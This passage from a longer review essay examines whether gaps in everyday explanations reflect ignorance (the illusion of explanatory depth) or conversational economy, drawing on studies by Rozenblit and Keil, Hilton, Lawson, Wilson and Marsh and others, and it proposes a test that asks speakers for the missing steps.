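| 2, devices | 202 | 3.38 | 3.13 | 3.4–3.5 |
| 3, devices | 242 | 4.22 | 3.82 | 2.92 |

Ratings for devices fell in all three studies, but ratings for procedures did not fall significantly. Körner and colleagues describe the overall effect on devices as medium to large (a correlation of 0.36), though the average fall was less than half a point in each study.

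The starting ratings are at least as informative as the fall that followed. Before explaining anything, participants in the first study rated their understanding of devices at about 2.6, well below "moderate". They were already aware of most of their ignorance, and the illusion that they understood more was a smaller error. The low level of knowledge does more to explain the gaps than the fall in the ratings does, since people will leave gaps even when they know how little they know.

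In the third study, the judges scored the explanations more than a full point below the participants' first ratings, so participants had overestimated themselves by far more than they later admitted. In the second study, however, the judges' scores were slightly higher than the participants' first ratings. Participants in the second study may have put more effort into their explanations because it offered shopping vouchers to the people who did best, while the third gave vouchers regardless of performance. If so, some of the low scores in the third study reflect short answers as well as poor knowledge.

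Participants may also lower their ratings just because thinking about a topic for a while makes them feel modest. Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, tested this with 100 people and eight mental disorders, including depression, schizophrenia and anorexia. Half of the participants explained each disorder, and the other half listed as many of its characteristics as they could. The average rating fell from 2.98 to 2.31 among those who explained, but hardly changed among those who listed characteristics (2.97 to 3.02). Ratings therefore fell only when people tried to explain how a disorder's features come about, not when they just thought about the disorder.

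### Why people misjudge their explanations in particular

Rozenblit and Keil gave several reasons why people misjudge how well they can explain things more than how well they know recipes or capital cities, and Körner and colleagues restate them.

One reason people don't notice gaps in their knowledge is lack of practice. People cook often and find out quickly when they have forgotten a step, but they rarely have to explain how a zip works, so they have had few chances to discover that they can't.

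Explanations also have no obvious end. Someone naming the capital of a country either comes up with a name or doesn't, and someone cooking pasta can tell when it is ready, but someone explaining a sewing machine could always go further. This makes it hard for people to judge in advance whether they could finish an explanation. The endless depth of explanation makes gaps harder to notice but doesn't cause them, so it matters less directly here than in the arguments of philosophers.

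People may also confuse what a device does with how it does it. Someone who uses zips every day knows that pulling the slider up closes the jacket, and may mistake this for knowing how the slider locks the teeth together. People are less likely to make this mistake about procedures, because knowing a procedure only requires knowing its steps.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) tested this idea by showing some people the internal parts of a device and others the whole device from outside. Those who saw the internal parts rated their understanding lower. Everyday language may encourage people to confuse how a device works with how to use it. The paper points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants to know which button to press, and would not be helped by an account of short-range radio waves. Some of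 the confidence in the first ratings may therefore come from people thinking about how to use the device.

In their last two studies, 11 and 12, Rozenblit and Keil looked for causes of the illusion and found evidence that the visible parts of a device contribute to it. People looking at a bicycle can follow the chain from the pedals to the back wheel and work out much of the mechanism on the spot. They may then mistake what they can work out by looking for something they already knew. Seeing these parts every day also makes the device feel familiar. This is consistent with the finding that a view of the internal parts lowers people's ratings, because those parts are normally hidden, and seeing them makes people notice how much they have never thought about.

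The division of cognitive labour may add to the illusion, because people can mistake what others know for what they know themselves. Zeveney and Marsh describe two earlier experiments that suggest this. Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that people who had just searched the internet for explanations felt more confident about explaining unrelated things. Kominsky and Keil found that people overestimated how many differences in meaning they could list between similar words, and did so more when they believed that experts could list many.

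If people borrow confidence from experts, they should have less of it where experts know little. Zeveney and Marsh chose to study mental disorders for this reason. Their participants thought that society understands devices better than mental disorders, and they had a larger illusion of understanding about devices. They rated their understanding of devices higher at first, but after they tried to explain, the two sets of ratings no longer differed significantly.

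This fits the idea, but another of their results fits it less well. People who thought that society understood devices well also rated their own understanding higher. If their confidence came from society's understanding, this link should have weakened once they had tried to explain the devices and found out how much they knew themselves. It was no weaker (the correlation was 0.29 before explaining and 0.41 after). Zeveney and Marsh note that participants judged society's understanding only after explaining, which may have influenced their answers.

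Two other proposed causes have less support. Adam Alter and colleagues argued in 2010 that the illusion comes from thinking abstractly, about the gist rather than the details. Körner and colleagues measured this style of thinking in two studies and found no reliable link to the fall in ratings. They also checked the pattern of statistical results in Alter's experiments and judged the evidence to be weak. Gaviria and Corredor tested whether people overestimate their understanding more when they have less spare mental capacity. In their study, 255 students rated their understanding of historical events, and some did so under time pressure while holding other material in memory. The extra load had no direct effect on the illusion, although students who did worse on the memory tasks tended to have a larger one.

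Gaviria and Corredor also object to Keil's account, in which people confuse a rough sense of how an area works with the ability to explain its details. If so, people should overestimate their understanding of all mechanisms to a similar degree. But in research by Fisher and Keil, university graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. Gaviria and Corredor suggest that people's ratings partly reflect what they think they ought to know. In earlier studies, they found that people overestimated their understanding more for topics they consider more socially desirable to know about.

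This correction seems fair, but it concerns why people overrate themselves, and Keil's claim that they lack the details does not depend on the reason. The graduates who could not explain thermodynamics had a gap in their knowledge whether they overrated themselves out of pride or because the subject felt familiar. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical paper that uses Keil's experiments, similarly separates understanding something from having the sense of understanding it, and a person can have either without the other.

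### Wilson and Keil's case against other explanations

The experiments show that people know less about devices than they first think, but this alone doesn't establish that their lack of knowledge is why everyday explanations are short. Wilson and Keil argued in 1998 that it is, by rejecting two other possible reasons.

Wilson and Keil doubt that people have the knowledge to fill the gaps but can't bring it to mind because memory and attention are limited. They point out that people have remembered and retold long stories for thousands of years, including some with far more complicated chains of causes than a car's ignition. This comparison is not quite fair, since a storyteller has usually told the story before, while most people explain an ignition system for the first time when someone asks. Their other observation, that the only way to get past shallow explanations seems to be to learn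 a theory, is convincing. If the only trouble were memory or attention, drivers could work out how a starter motor turns given a quiet afternoon to think about it, but most could not.

People may instead keep explanations short out of consideration for the listener. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers follow a rule against giving more information than a conversation needs. Wilson and Keil accept that social reasons account for some short explanations, but point out that people also explain things to themselves. A person may wonder how something works, decide that they know, and think no more about it. That explanation is still shallow, even though there is no listener to consider. Wilson and Keil suspect that these private explanations strengthen the illusion, because nobody asks to hear them in full.

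This argument works well for mechanisms, and Wilson and Keil's main examples of shallow explanations (cars, blenders and gyroscopes) are all mechanisms. It works less well for an argument with a missing premise. The annotator who explained the sentence about men in green hats did not write that men in green hats are men, and nobody would put that down to ignorance. The annotator would not have spelled it out in private either, because people skip obvious steps when they think as well as when they talk. A step missing from someone's private reasoning may therefore be one they know.

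## The view that people leave out what the listener can supply

People often leave out steps they know because the listener knows them too. On this view, a gap in an explanation usually means that the speaker has correctly judged what the listener knows, and filling it would make the explanation worse. A car owner who tells a neighbour "it froze overnight" does not add that radiators contain water, and the neighbour would wonder why if they did.

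### Enthymemes and Grice's maxims

Aristotle noticed in the *Rhetoric* that speakers can leave out what their audience already knows. A speaker who wants to show that Dorieus won a contest with a crown as its prize need only say that he won at the Olympic games. Everybody knows the prize there is a crown, so the audience adds the premise. Aristotle called the arguments of orators enthymemes, and he thought spelling out every obvious step wasted words. Later logicians made the missing premise part of the definition of an enthymeme.

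An enthymeme that works for one audience can fail for another, since someone who has never heard of the Olympic crown cannot infer the prize from the victory. In 2004, the philosopher Douglas Walton built a theory of explanation around this dependence on the audience. He treats an explanation as a move in a dialogue, where one person asks about something they do not understand and the other succeeds if the asker then understands it. The first answer can be short because the asker can ask again.

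Walton also separates explaining from arguing. People argue for a conclusion that the listener doubts, and explain something that the listener already accepts. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews research on how people explain things to each other, and gives an example that can be either. "The water is hot because the central heating is on" is an explanation for someone with a hand under the tap, but an argument for someone who has not touched the water. The person at the tap can guess that the heating also warms the tap water, but the other person must already know this for the argument to work.

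Grice thought that people in conversation normally cooperate, and so try to say what is true, informative, relevant and clear. His maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the conversation requires and no more, so it also counts against leaving out what the listener needs. Because listeners expect speakers to follow Grice's maxims, they can also work out things that nobody has said. If someone asks how the food was and hears that it was "certainly healthy", they will probably conclude that it did not taste good.

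Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, show how a listener can fill in what an explanation leaves out. Bob asks Alice why she is tanned, and she says that she was in Rome. Suppose Bob knows that she could have got the tan either from a sunny trip to Rome or from a tanning salon. He does not know whether she was in Rome, whether it was sunny there, or whether she went to a salon. These three unknowns allow eight combinations, and she would be tanned in five of them. Her explanation is true in only two of the five, because Rome can have caused the tan only if it was sunny. Bob can therefore infer that it was sunny in Rome, but not whether she also went to a salon.

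Bob therefore learns that it was sunny in Rome, although Alice never mentioned the weather. He supplies the missing premise by assuming that her explanation is true. If he knew that it had rained in Rome all week, he could not do this, and her answer would puzzle him.

### Hilton's conversational model

In *A conversational model of causal explanation* (1991), the psychologist Denis Hilton applies Grice's maxims to explanations of why things happen and divides explaining into two stages. People first work out what caused the event, looking for the account most likely to be true. They then "tune" this account to a particular question and listener. This second stage can leave a gap in the explanation even when the speaker has worked out the cause in full.

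Hilton's main example is the *Challenger* space shuttle, which broke apart soon after its launch in January 1986. Someone could explain the disaster by saying that NASA launched the shuttle in cold weather. A listener who knows nothing about rockets would not see the connection without also hearing that rubber rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and that rubber stiffens in the cold and seals badly. A listener who already knows about the cold would learn more from hearing about the seals. Someone asking about the shuttle's design also needs to hear about the seals, while someone asking about the decision to launch needs to hear about the weather. Both answers come from the same account and are equally likely to be true.

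Hilton also tested whether people will drop a cause from an explanation while still believing that it contributed. In one example, a watch breaks when a hammer strikes it, and the obvious explanation is the hammer blow. When participants learned that this was a routine factory test, they rated that explanation as less informative, relevant and good, but no less true. A fault in the glass now looks like a better answer, because the other watches survive the hammer.

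Participants reacted differently to a story about a factory worker with lung cancer. They first learned that cancer was nine times as common in his factory as in comparable industries, and then that he smoked heavily and had a family history of the disease. This time they also became less convinced that the factory had caused the cancer. People can reject an explanation either because they doubt it or because it is no longer worth saying. Hilton took these results from a then-unpublished manuscript and gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how large the differences were.

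In another experiment, people rated explanations of why a man called John stopped at a restaurant to eat. They rated "he was hungry" as more informative than "he had money in his pocket", although he needed both. But when they already knew that John was hungry, they rated the money as more informative and relevant than they otherwise did. So whether a fact is too obvious to mention depends on what the listener has already heard.

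### How a contrast picks out one cause

Grice's maxims require speakers to be relevant, but do not specify which of an event's many causes is relevant. Hilton, like van Fraassen, thinks every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". The speaker compares what happened with a case in which it did not, and names what differs. Lombrozo (2012), in *Explanation and Abductive Inference*, illustrates this with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". That explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the question was presumably why he robbed anything at all.

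The philosopher Peter Lipton stated the rule more exactly in 1990. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one should name a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where Q did not happen. One of his examples is paresis, a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and that few of them get. "Jones had syphilis" fails Hempel's test, because it would not have let anyone predict that Jones would get paresis. But it is a good answer to why Jones rather than Smith got paresis, though only if Smith never had syphilis.

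People seldom state the contrast when they ask why something happened. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed that they are then comparing the event with what normally happens. Suppose a train crashes, and would not have crashed if it had been slower or lighter, or if a rail had not been bent. If trains normally run at that speed with that load, people will call the bent rail the cause. They treat the speed and load as background conditions and usually do not mention them.

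Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, developed this into a psychological theory, the abnormal conditions focus model. In their experiments, participants read about an event along with three further facts: whether other people do the same thing, whether this person does it elsewhere, and whether it has happened before. Two of the events were:

- Ralph trips over Linda while dancing. Almost everyone else trips over her, Ralph trips over almost everyone else, and he has almost always tripped over her in the past.
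- Sally buys something at the supermarket. Almost everyone else buys something there, Sally buys something at almost every other supermarket, and she has almost always bought something at this one.

The facts follow the same pattern in both cases, so someone who used only these facts should explain both events in the same way, but participants did not. They explained the tripping by something special about Ralph and something special about Linda, but they thought that nothing special about Sally or the supermarket explained the purchase. Hilton interprets this as participants using their own knowledge that most people buy something in supermarkets but do not usually trip over their dancing partners. This is some of the best evidence that people supply missing premises, because the participants did it without being asked.

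However, people do not always name the abnormal cause. *Inference From Explanation*, by Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, reports an experiment with 154 participants. Some saw two balls that each had to get past a barrier before they could knock a third ball through a gate. One barrier let balls through 80% of the time and the other only 20%. Other participants saw two employees set off a motion detector by entering an office, when their boss had told one of them to stay away. If the outcome needed both causes, 89% of participants named the abnormal one (the ball that was unlikely to get through, or the employee who should have stayed away). If either cause would have been enough, only 32% did.

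Kirfel and colleagues then reversed the task by telling participants which cause another viewer had named and asking them to work out whether it was the normal or the abnormal one. Participants followed the same pattern in their answers, though they were less certain when either cause would have been enough. Similarly, if a student needed to pass two tests to get into medical school and says that she got in because she passed anatomy, listeners will probably conclude that anatomy was her weak subject.

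Speakers can also tell a listener something by leaving a cause out. In another example from Harding and colleagues, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before, and finds Charlie cross. He asks Alice why, and she says "because you were late". Bob already knew that his lateness was one reason, but he can now conclude that the forgotten birthday was not another, since Alice would have mentioned it.

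### The same fire for three listeners

Suppose a thatched cottage burns down in a dry summer. Nobody had swept the chimney for three years, the soot in it caught fire, and a spark landed on the roof. The owner knows all this and has to explain the fire to a young child, an insurer and a chemist.

| Listener | Explanation | What the owner omits | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | "A spark flew out of the chimney and landed on the straw roof." | The soot, the drought and the chemistry | The child knows that sparks can burn things, and could not do much with the rest |
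| Insurer | "Nobody had swept the chimney for three years, and the soot caught fire." | That sparks set fire to thatch, and how | The insurer knows that thatch burns, and wants to know whether the owner kept to the policy |
| Chemist | "The straw was so dry that a spark could heat it until it gave off flammable gas, without having to boil off much water first." | The neglected chimney, and the need for oxygen | The chemist knows about oxygen, and is asking how one spark could be enough |

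All three explanations are true and do not compete, but the owner leaves things out for different reasons. The insurer and the chemist could supply most of what the owner does not tell them. The owner leaves the chemistry out for the child, who could not supply it, because it would not help. The phrase "what the listener can supply" is therefore slightly too narrow, since the view also has to cover what the listener cannot use.

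The philosopher N. R. Hanson gave a similar example in 1958. After a fatal road accident, a physician names a haemorrhage as the cause of death, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake, and a town planner the tall shrubs at the corner. Harding and colleagues argue that the listener matters, not the speaker's profession. If the physician had seen the accident and a court asked whether the driver was distracted, an answer about internal injuries would be no use.

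They also use a calculation to show why mentioning one cause can be better than mentioning another. A thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby, also has a thatched roof and is deciding whether to replace it. He knows about the thatch and the drought, but not which of them causes fires. He thinks four answers are equally likely: thatch alone, drought alone, only the two together, or either one. Replacing the roof scores 0. Keeping it scores +1 if drought alone causes fires and −1 in the other three cases.

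In fact, a fire needs both thatch and drought, so Bob should replace his roof. Before he hears any explanation, keeping it has an expected score of −1/2. If Alice says "because the roof was thatched", she rules out drought alone, and the expected score falls to −1. If she says "because of the drought", she rules out thatch alone, which leaves one good case and two bad ones, and the expected score rises to −1/3. Each explanation rules out one of four possibilities, so they are equally informative, but the thatch explanation makes the right choice clearer and the drought explanation makes it slightly less clear.

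Harding and colleagues define a good explanation as one that helps the listener do better at whatever the listener is trying to do. The speaker in their model also considers the effort of saying and understanding the words, so a detail that would not help the listener is not worth adding. Most people who ask why something happened have no specific task in mind. For them, the model assumes a more general goal of knowing what one could change to make the event happen or not happen.

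### When more detail makes an explanation worse

Extra detail takes time and may also do harm. In *The structure and function of explanations*, Lombrozo argues that explanations help people generalise from one case to others. When someone says that lightning started a forest fire, the listener learns what to expect of other forests in other storms. Adding that the lightning struck at 22.04 on a Tuesday would not help the listener predict the next fire, and might make them wonder whether the time and day mattered.

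Lombrozo describes an experiment by Bob Rehder that supports this. Participants learned about invented categories, such as a "Kehoe ant", and judged whether a property of one example would also appear in another. Without an explanation, they relied on how similar the two examples were overall. When told that one feature caused the property, they mostly ignored overall similarity and checked for that feature. An explanation that listed every feature of the ant could not have guided them this way.

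Narrowing attention like this may lead people to miss details that turn out to matter. Lombrozo's later review, *Explanation*, reports that people who produce explanations sometimes learn less about details that are peculiar to one case or irrelevant to what they are explaining.

Irrelevant details can also weaken the effect of relevant ones. Miller describes a study by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger in which participants predicted the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When participants also read irrelevant facts about the student, they predicted higher grades for the one who studied 3 hours and lower grades for the one who studied 31. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared among participants who learned that the facts about the student were a random selection. People apparently assume that whatever someone chooses to tell them is relevant. The participants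 were making predictions rather than judging explanations, but a listener could easily make the same assumption about an explanation.

The philosopher Michael Strevens has a different argument for leaving things out. In his 2008 book *Depth*, he starts with a set of causal facts that together imply the event, then removes or loosens whatever he can without losing the implication. The facts that remain are the ones that made a difference. In Popper's example, a thread that can hold one pound breaks under two. The explanation can replace the exact weight with "more than one pound", and Strevens would call this looser version better. Like Craver and Kaplan, he would also leave out the weight's colour.

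Strevens's argument has nothing to do with listeners. Harding and colleagues quote him comparing a philosopher who studies how scientists communicate to an astronomer who studies how the atmosphere distorts starlight in order to see the stars better. His argument also permits fewer omissions than Grice's maxims do. Under it, a speaker could never leave out the fact that the thread can hold only one pound, however well the listener knew it, because the remaining facts don't imply that the thread breaks. Only the conversational view allows speakers to leave out a premise that the conclusion depends on, as the car owner does by not mentioning that the radiator was full.

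People also seem to like longer explanations. In the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*, Ulrike Hahn discusses a study in which Zemla and colleagues examined answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm 5". Readers tended to rate answers higher when they gave several causes. In a controlled follow-up, participants preferred explanations with two causal mechanisms to those with one. Hahn suggests that this is less surprising if people also use explanations to persuade, since two arguments can make a stronger case than one. The result is evidence against a general preference for short explanations. It is weaker evidence against the conversational view, because people reading a forum for simple explanations probably did not already know the second mechanism.

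### What the view predicts and what it assumes

If speakers leave out what their listeners can supply, they should be able to state the missing part when someone asks. On Keil's account, by contrast, they would often have little to add. Speakers should also leave out more when they think the listener knows more.

Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues (1993) tested whether people adjust their explanations to what the listener knows in *Attribution in conversational context*. Participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a fight at school. The report described both George and the circumstances of the fight. Participants then explained the assault to a researcher posing as another participant. They believed that this listener knew about George, about the circumstances, or about neither. They tended to name the cause that the listener did not know about. In a second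 experiment, participants changed their explanation of the same event for listeners who knew different things.

Every participant had the full report, so ignorance cannot explain what they left out. Adjusting an explanation to the listener also did not seem to take unusual social skill, since people who pay close attention to the impression they make were no better at it, and if anything slightly worse. However, the experiments mainly show that speakers change which cause they name, and are weaker evidence that speakers say less to people who know more.

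Slugoski and colleagues also told participants what the listener knew. In ordinary life, speakers have to guess, and the conversational view works only if they guess correctly. A speaker who overestimates what the listener knows will leave out something the listener needs, and may not notice, because the explanation seems complete to anyone who knows the missing part. Readers of a written explanation usually can't ask for the missing part, as a listener in conversation can.

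Even a speaker who judges the listener correctly may leave out things that the listener cannot supply. In *Empathy in Explanation* (2025), participants played a doctor explaining something to a patient, and some of them seemed to consider how much regret the explanation would cause. A doctor who leaves out a cause to spare the patient's feelings cannot expect the patient to fill it in.

An annotator knows even less than a speaker about what the audience can supply. The person who wrote "The men are attending the festival" was not answering anyone in particular. Almost any adult reader could add that a gay pride festival is a festival, but some programs might not be able to, and the annotator could not know which programs would later learn from the sentence.

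## Do the gaps show ignorance or economy?

The simplest way to tell whether a speaker left out a step from ignorance or for economy, to be brief, is to ask for the missing step. Psychologists have come close to running this test, but most of the evidence is about related questions: what people know about a device when they have no reason to be brief, whether they can explain more with help, and why they rate their understanding lower after explaining.

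### Bicycles drawn from memory

In *The science of cycology* (2006), Lawson asked people to complete a sketch of a bicycle by drawing in the pedals, the chain and the missing part of the frame. For each part, they then circled which of four pictures showed it in its usual place. Lawson counted only errors that would have badly impaired the bicycle. In some drawings the frame joined the two wheels, so nobody could have steered. In others the chain ran round both wheels and would have had to stretch whenever the rider turned.

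The non-experts were psychology students, applicants and applicants' parents at the University of Liverpool, most of whom rarely or never cycled. Two groups of non-experts and a group of keen cyclists also rated their knowledge of bicycles from 1 to 7, before and after the tasks.

| Group | People | At least one error in the drawing | At least one error with the pictures | Rating before | Rating after |
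|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Non-experts told to think about function | 94 | 60% | 55% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 58 | 16% | 12% | not reported | not reported |
| Keen cyclists | 68 | 9% | 13% | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Economy cannot explain these errors, because circling the right picture takes no more effort than circling a wrong one, and a chain around the front wheel is a mistake rather than an omission. The participants were also familiar with bicycles. Even among those who rarely or never cycled, 97% had learned to ride and 45% owned a bicycle.

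Lawson gave one group a "heavy and rather patronizing hint". She told them that wobbly lines did not matter, and asked them to think about what the pedals and chain do and how a rider steers. If people had the knowledge but hadn't thought to use it, the hint should have helped, but this group made more errors. Lawson attributes most of the increase to the group's larger share of women, since women made about three times as many errors as men. Experience did not fully explain that difference, because men who seldom cycled did about as well as women who cycled often. Keen cyclists, most of whom were men, still made fewer errors than non-experts of the same sex.

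Non-experts lowered their ratings by only 0.1 or 0.2 of a point, not a significant fall, although one participant said afterwards, "I think I know less than I thought". People can evidently lack basic knowledge of a mechanism without lowering their ratings much, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how much they are missing.

When non-experts could look at a real bicycle, they did about as well as the cyclists. Lawson connects this with Kevin O'Regan's idea that people use the world as an "outside memory" and need not remember where the chain goes if they can look. This is also a kind of economy, but it saves memory rather than words. Someone who never memorized a detail cannot supply it when the bicycle is out of sight, however willing they are to explain.

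People may make some errors because they fail to use what they know. One participant commented, "I did not think long enough about the front wheel turning". This person knew that the front wheel steers, and could have worked out that a chain cannot go round it. Lawson, a diver, made a similar mistake when she offered to fetch weight belts for herself and two friends from a boat in a harbour. She slipped into the water with all three belts, sank, and had to drop her friends' belts to reach the ladder. She had carried lead belts for years and knew that her own left her only just buoyant.

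Lawson tested one device and three of its parts, and she says that researchers need to try the same with other everyday objects.

### Whether help brings out more

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suspected that people know more about mechanisms than they manage to write down. Their 83 students explained a zip and a hand-operated air pump. Some first listed similar things (for a zip, perhaps a button, Velcro or a staple) and completed sentences about how these were like and unlike the device. The others first described only what the device looked like. The researchers expected the comparisons to bring causes to mind and so produce deeper explanations.

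Instead, students who had made the comparisons lowered their ratings after explaining by 0.45 standard deviations more than the others did. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz conclude that the explanations stayed shallow. This would be good evidence of ignorance if independent judges had scored the explanations, but the study had only the students' own ratings. As Silk-Eglit and Kurtz acknowledge, the comparisons may have improved the explanations and also made students rate themselves more strictly, because someone who has just thought about how a zip differs from Velcro may see more clearly what is missing. The comparisons may also have been the wrong kind of help. Students often wrote that the other fasteners "hold things together" as well, but very rarely said how.

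Limited memory could also make people leave steps they know out of an explanation, though Wilson and Keil rejected this possibility. In Gaviria and Corredor's memory experiment, extra load had no direct effect on the illusion, but this is limited evidence on the question. Students under extra load had to remember a pattern of four coloured boxes and two nonsense syllables while they took up to four seconds to rate their understanding of an event. The other group had to remember only three boxes in a line and had no time limit.

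Memory performance was weakly correlated with the illusion (−0.23 and −0.26 in the two groups). Gaviria and Corredor found this in an exploratory analysis, and they cannot tell whether it reflects the students' memory capacity, the load, or both. Effort could also explain it. The memory score included questions that checked whether students were paying attention, and a student who wasn't trying could have done badly on those and also rated themselves carelessly.

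A bigger limitation is that students were under memory load while they rated themselves, not while they explained, so the experiment is about misjudging one's knowledge. To find out whether memory load makes people leave out steps they know, researchers would have to impose it during the explanation, then remove it and ask for the missing steps.

### Why ratings fall after people explain

Researchers usually assume that people's ratings of their understanding fall because trying to explain something reveals gaps in their knowledge of it. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) calls this assumption the specificity principle and tests it in three preregistered experiments. Participants rated their understanding of six things, tried to explain one of them, and rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the thing they had tried to explain, but also for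 others. For example, after trying to explain how a zip works, people thought they knew less about how snow forms than they had before.

Thinking about zips can't reveal a gap in someone's knowledge of snow, so at least some of the fall in ratings must be a general loss of confidence. Some of it may not depend on producing an explanation. *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, by Julianne Wilson (not the Wilson who wrote with Keil), reports that in two of the experiments a comparison group copied out an explanation instead of writing their own. Their ratings also fell, but by less.

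Wilson and Marsh (2024), in *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, found the same spread among household devices. They analysed ratings from 69 students, who rated twelve devices, explained six of them, rating each again straight after explaining it, and then rated the other six again. The average rating over all twelve devices fell from 4.12 to 3.40, and ratings fell more for the devices students had not explained.

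Wilson and Marsh suggest that the students overgeneralised from their failures. The task order may have exaggerated this, because students re-rated the unexplained devices last, after six attempts at explaining, but re-rated the first explained device after only one.

The specificity principle is still partly right. Two research assistants counted the causal links in each explanation, where a link is one part of the device acting on another. Students whose explanations had fewer links lowered their ratings more for the devices they had explained. The number of links did not predict how much they lowered their ratings for the other devices.

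The doctoral thesis *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (Meyers, 2024), which reports six preregistered experiments, accounts for both results. In its model, failing to explain something shows people the gaps in their knowledge of it and temporarily makes them feel they know less about most other things. When people's explanations, as scored by ChatGPT, were much worse than they had expected, their ratings fell further, but only for the thing they had explained. When Meyers added common procedures to the things participants rated, the illusion disappeared. If the fall in ratings can depend on what else is on the list, it can't be a reliable count of missing steps.

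This makes the fall in ratings weaker evidence of ignorance, because people can lose confidence without finding any particular gap. But it gives little support to the economy view, because someone who knew the steps and had only been brief would have little reason to lose confidence, and even less to lose it about snow.

The first ratings may also be too high because people confuse how a device works with how to use it. In the picture experiment from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, 329 students rated how well they understood 41 devices. The average was 5.37 out of 7 when the pictures showed whole devices and 4.22 when they showed the parts. Every device was rated lower when its parts were shown, except a spray bottle, whose ratings were almost the same either way.

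In the second experiment, 381 students saw no pictures. Some answered true-or-false questions about what things are for, such as whether people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. Others answered questions about mechanisms, such as whether scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. None of the questions concerned the 41 devices. Students who answered the mechanism questions rated their understanding at 4.84 on average, compared with 5.10 for those who answered the function questions and 5.11 for those who answered none. The researchers cautiously suggest that people think about function by default, which would explain why the function questions barely affected the ratings.

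They also offer other explanations. Students who saw unfamiliar parts in a picture may have found a real gap in their knowledge. The mechanism questions were also harder than the function questions, and any hard question might lower people's confidence, much as explaining a zip did. But devices with larger rating differences in one experiment tended to have larger differences in the other (a correlation of 0.32), so the questions probably did more than lower confidence in general.

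Silk-Eglit and Kurtz got a similar result by changing only the wording. They asked some students to rate how well they understood the physical and mechanical workings of each device, and those students' ratings later fell by 0.60 standard deviations less than the other students' ratings. But confusion between use and mechanism can't explain the whole illusion. Rozenblit and Keil's participants read an example of a mechanistic explanation before they rated anything. They also overrated their understanding of tides and earthquakes, which have no use to confuse with a mechanism.

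The confusion suggests a reason for gaps that has little to do with ignorance or economy. Someone who says that a can opener works by gripping the rim of the tin while you turn the handle has given a good answer to a question about how to use one. They left out the mechanism because they thought that was the question. They may or may not know how the blade and the toothed wheel work together, and one would have to ask again to find out.

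### A week later

Wilson also tested whether the illusion comes back. In her second experiment, 133 students rated twelve devices, explained six of them, and returned seven to ten days later. Their ratings of the explained devices fell in the first session, as usual. By the second session the ratings had risen slightly but were still well below where they started.

Wilson considers whether the original fall in ratings was only regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be closer to the average when measured again. She argues that if it were, the ratings should have gone back up, but they recovered only a small part of the fall. A stronger test would have included a group who came back without having explained anything. Without that group, it is hard to separate the lasting effect of explaining from the effect of rating the same devices twice.

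In the second session, students also rated six new devices, including a bicycle and a washing machine. Their ratings averaged 2.91 for new devices they were about to explain and 3.13 for devices they had explained the week before and were about to explain again, which was not a significant difference. Wilson concludes that the students had become more cautious about devices in general. That would fit the two-effects model only if the loss of confidence lasted longer than "for a while" suggests. But nobody had rated the new devices in the first session, and students may find a washing machine harder to understand than a can opener.

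Wilson asked the students whether they had looked up any of the devices between the sessions, and excluded their ratings of those devices. She did this for 22 students, about one in six. Some of them may just have been curious, but people look things up when they don't know them, and students who had merely kept their explanations short would have had no need to.

### Asking for the missing steps

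None of these studies shows how many of the steps missing from an explanation the speaker could have supplied. A test that would show this is easy to describe:

1. Ask someone to explain how a thing works, and tell them who the explanation is for.
2. Compare their answer with a full account of the mechanism, and list the steps they left out.
3. Ask about each of those steps, in words that do not give the answer away.
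4. Divide the number of steps they can supply by the number they left out.

If a speaker leaves out six steps and can supply four when asked, they knew about two-thirds of what was missing. On Keil's account, this fraction should usually be low for explanations of mechanisms, while on the conversational account it should be high. Speakers who omit steps to save a listener's time should also volunteer the steps they know when the listener knows nothing about the subject.

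Suppose someone says that a bicycle moves because "you push the pedals and the wheels go round". A listener could ask what the pedals turn and which wheel the chain drives. A correct answer shows that the speaker left out something they knew or could work out. "I don't know" suggests ignorance, and "both wheels" shows a false belief, which is worse than a gap. If the speaker says "both wheels" but changes their mind when asked what happens when the rider turns the front wheel, they knew the relevant facts but had not connected them.

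The bicycle has to be out of sight during the test, since Lawson's non-experts could find most of the answers by looking. People can also guess, so it would help to ask the same questions of people who have not explained anything and see how often they are right. A speaker who takes a minute to answer may be working the step out for the first time, which would mean they did not leave it out for brevity.

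Participants in Rozenblit and Keil's procedure already answer one question of this kind after explaining a device. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz used the same procedure and asked how pulling the handle of an air pump makes air enter the chamber. They analysed how people rated themselves after answering, but did not report how many answered correctly.

Using instructions adapted from Rozenblit and Keil, Wilson and Marsh asked students to tell "as complete a story as you can, with no gaps", and to say exactly how each step causes the next. This removes most of the usual reasons for brevity, since giving a full answer when someone has asked for one is consistent with Grice's maxims. A step that is still missing is therefore more likely to be one the student did not know, though students who take part for course credit may leave out steps they know to save effort. In the studies by Körner and colleagues,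 explanations seem to have been better when prizes depended on them. Wilson and Marsh counted the links that students wrote, but did not ask them about the links they left out.

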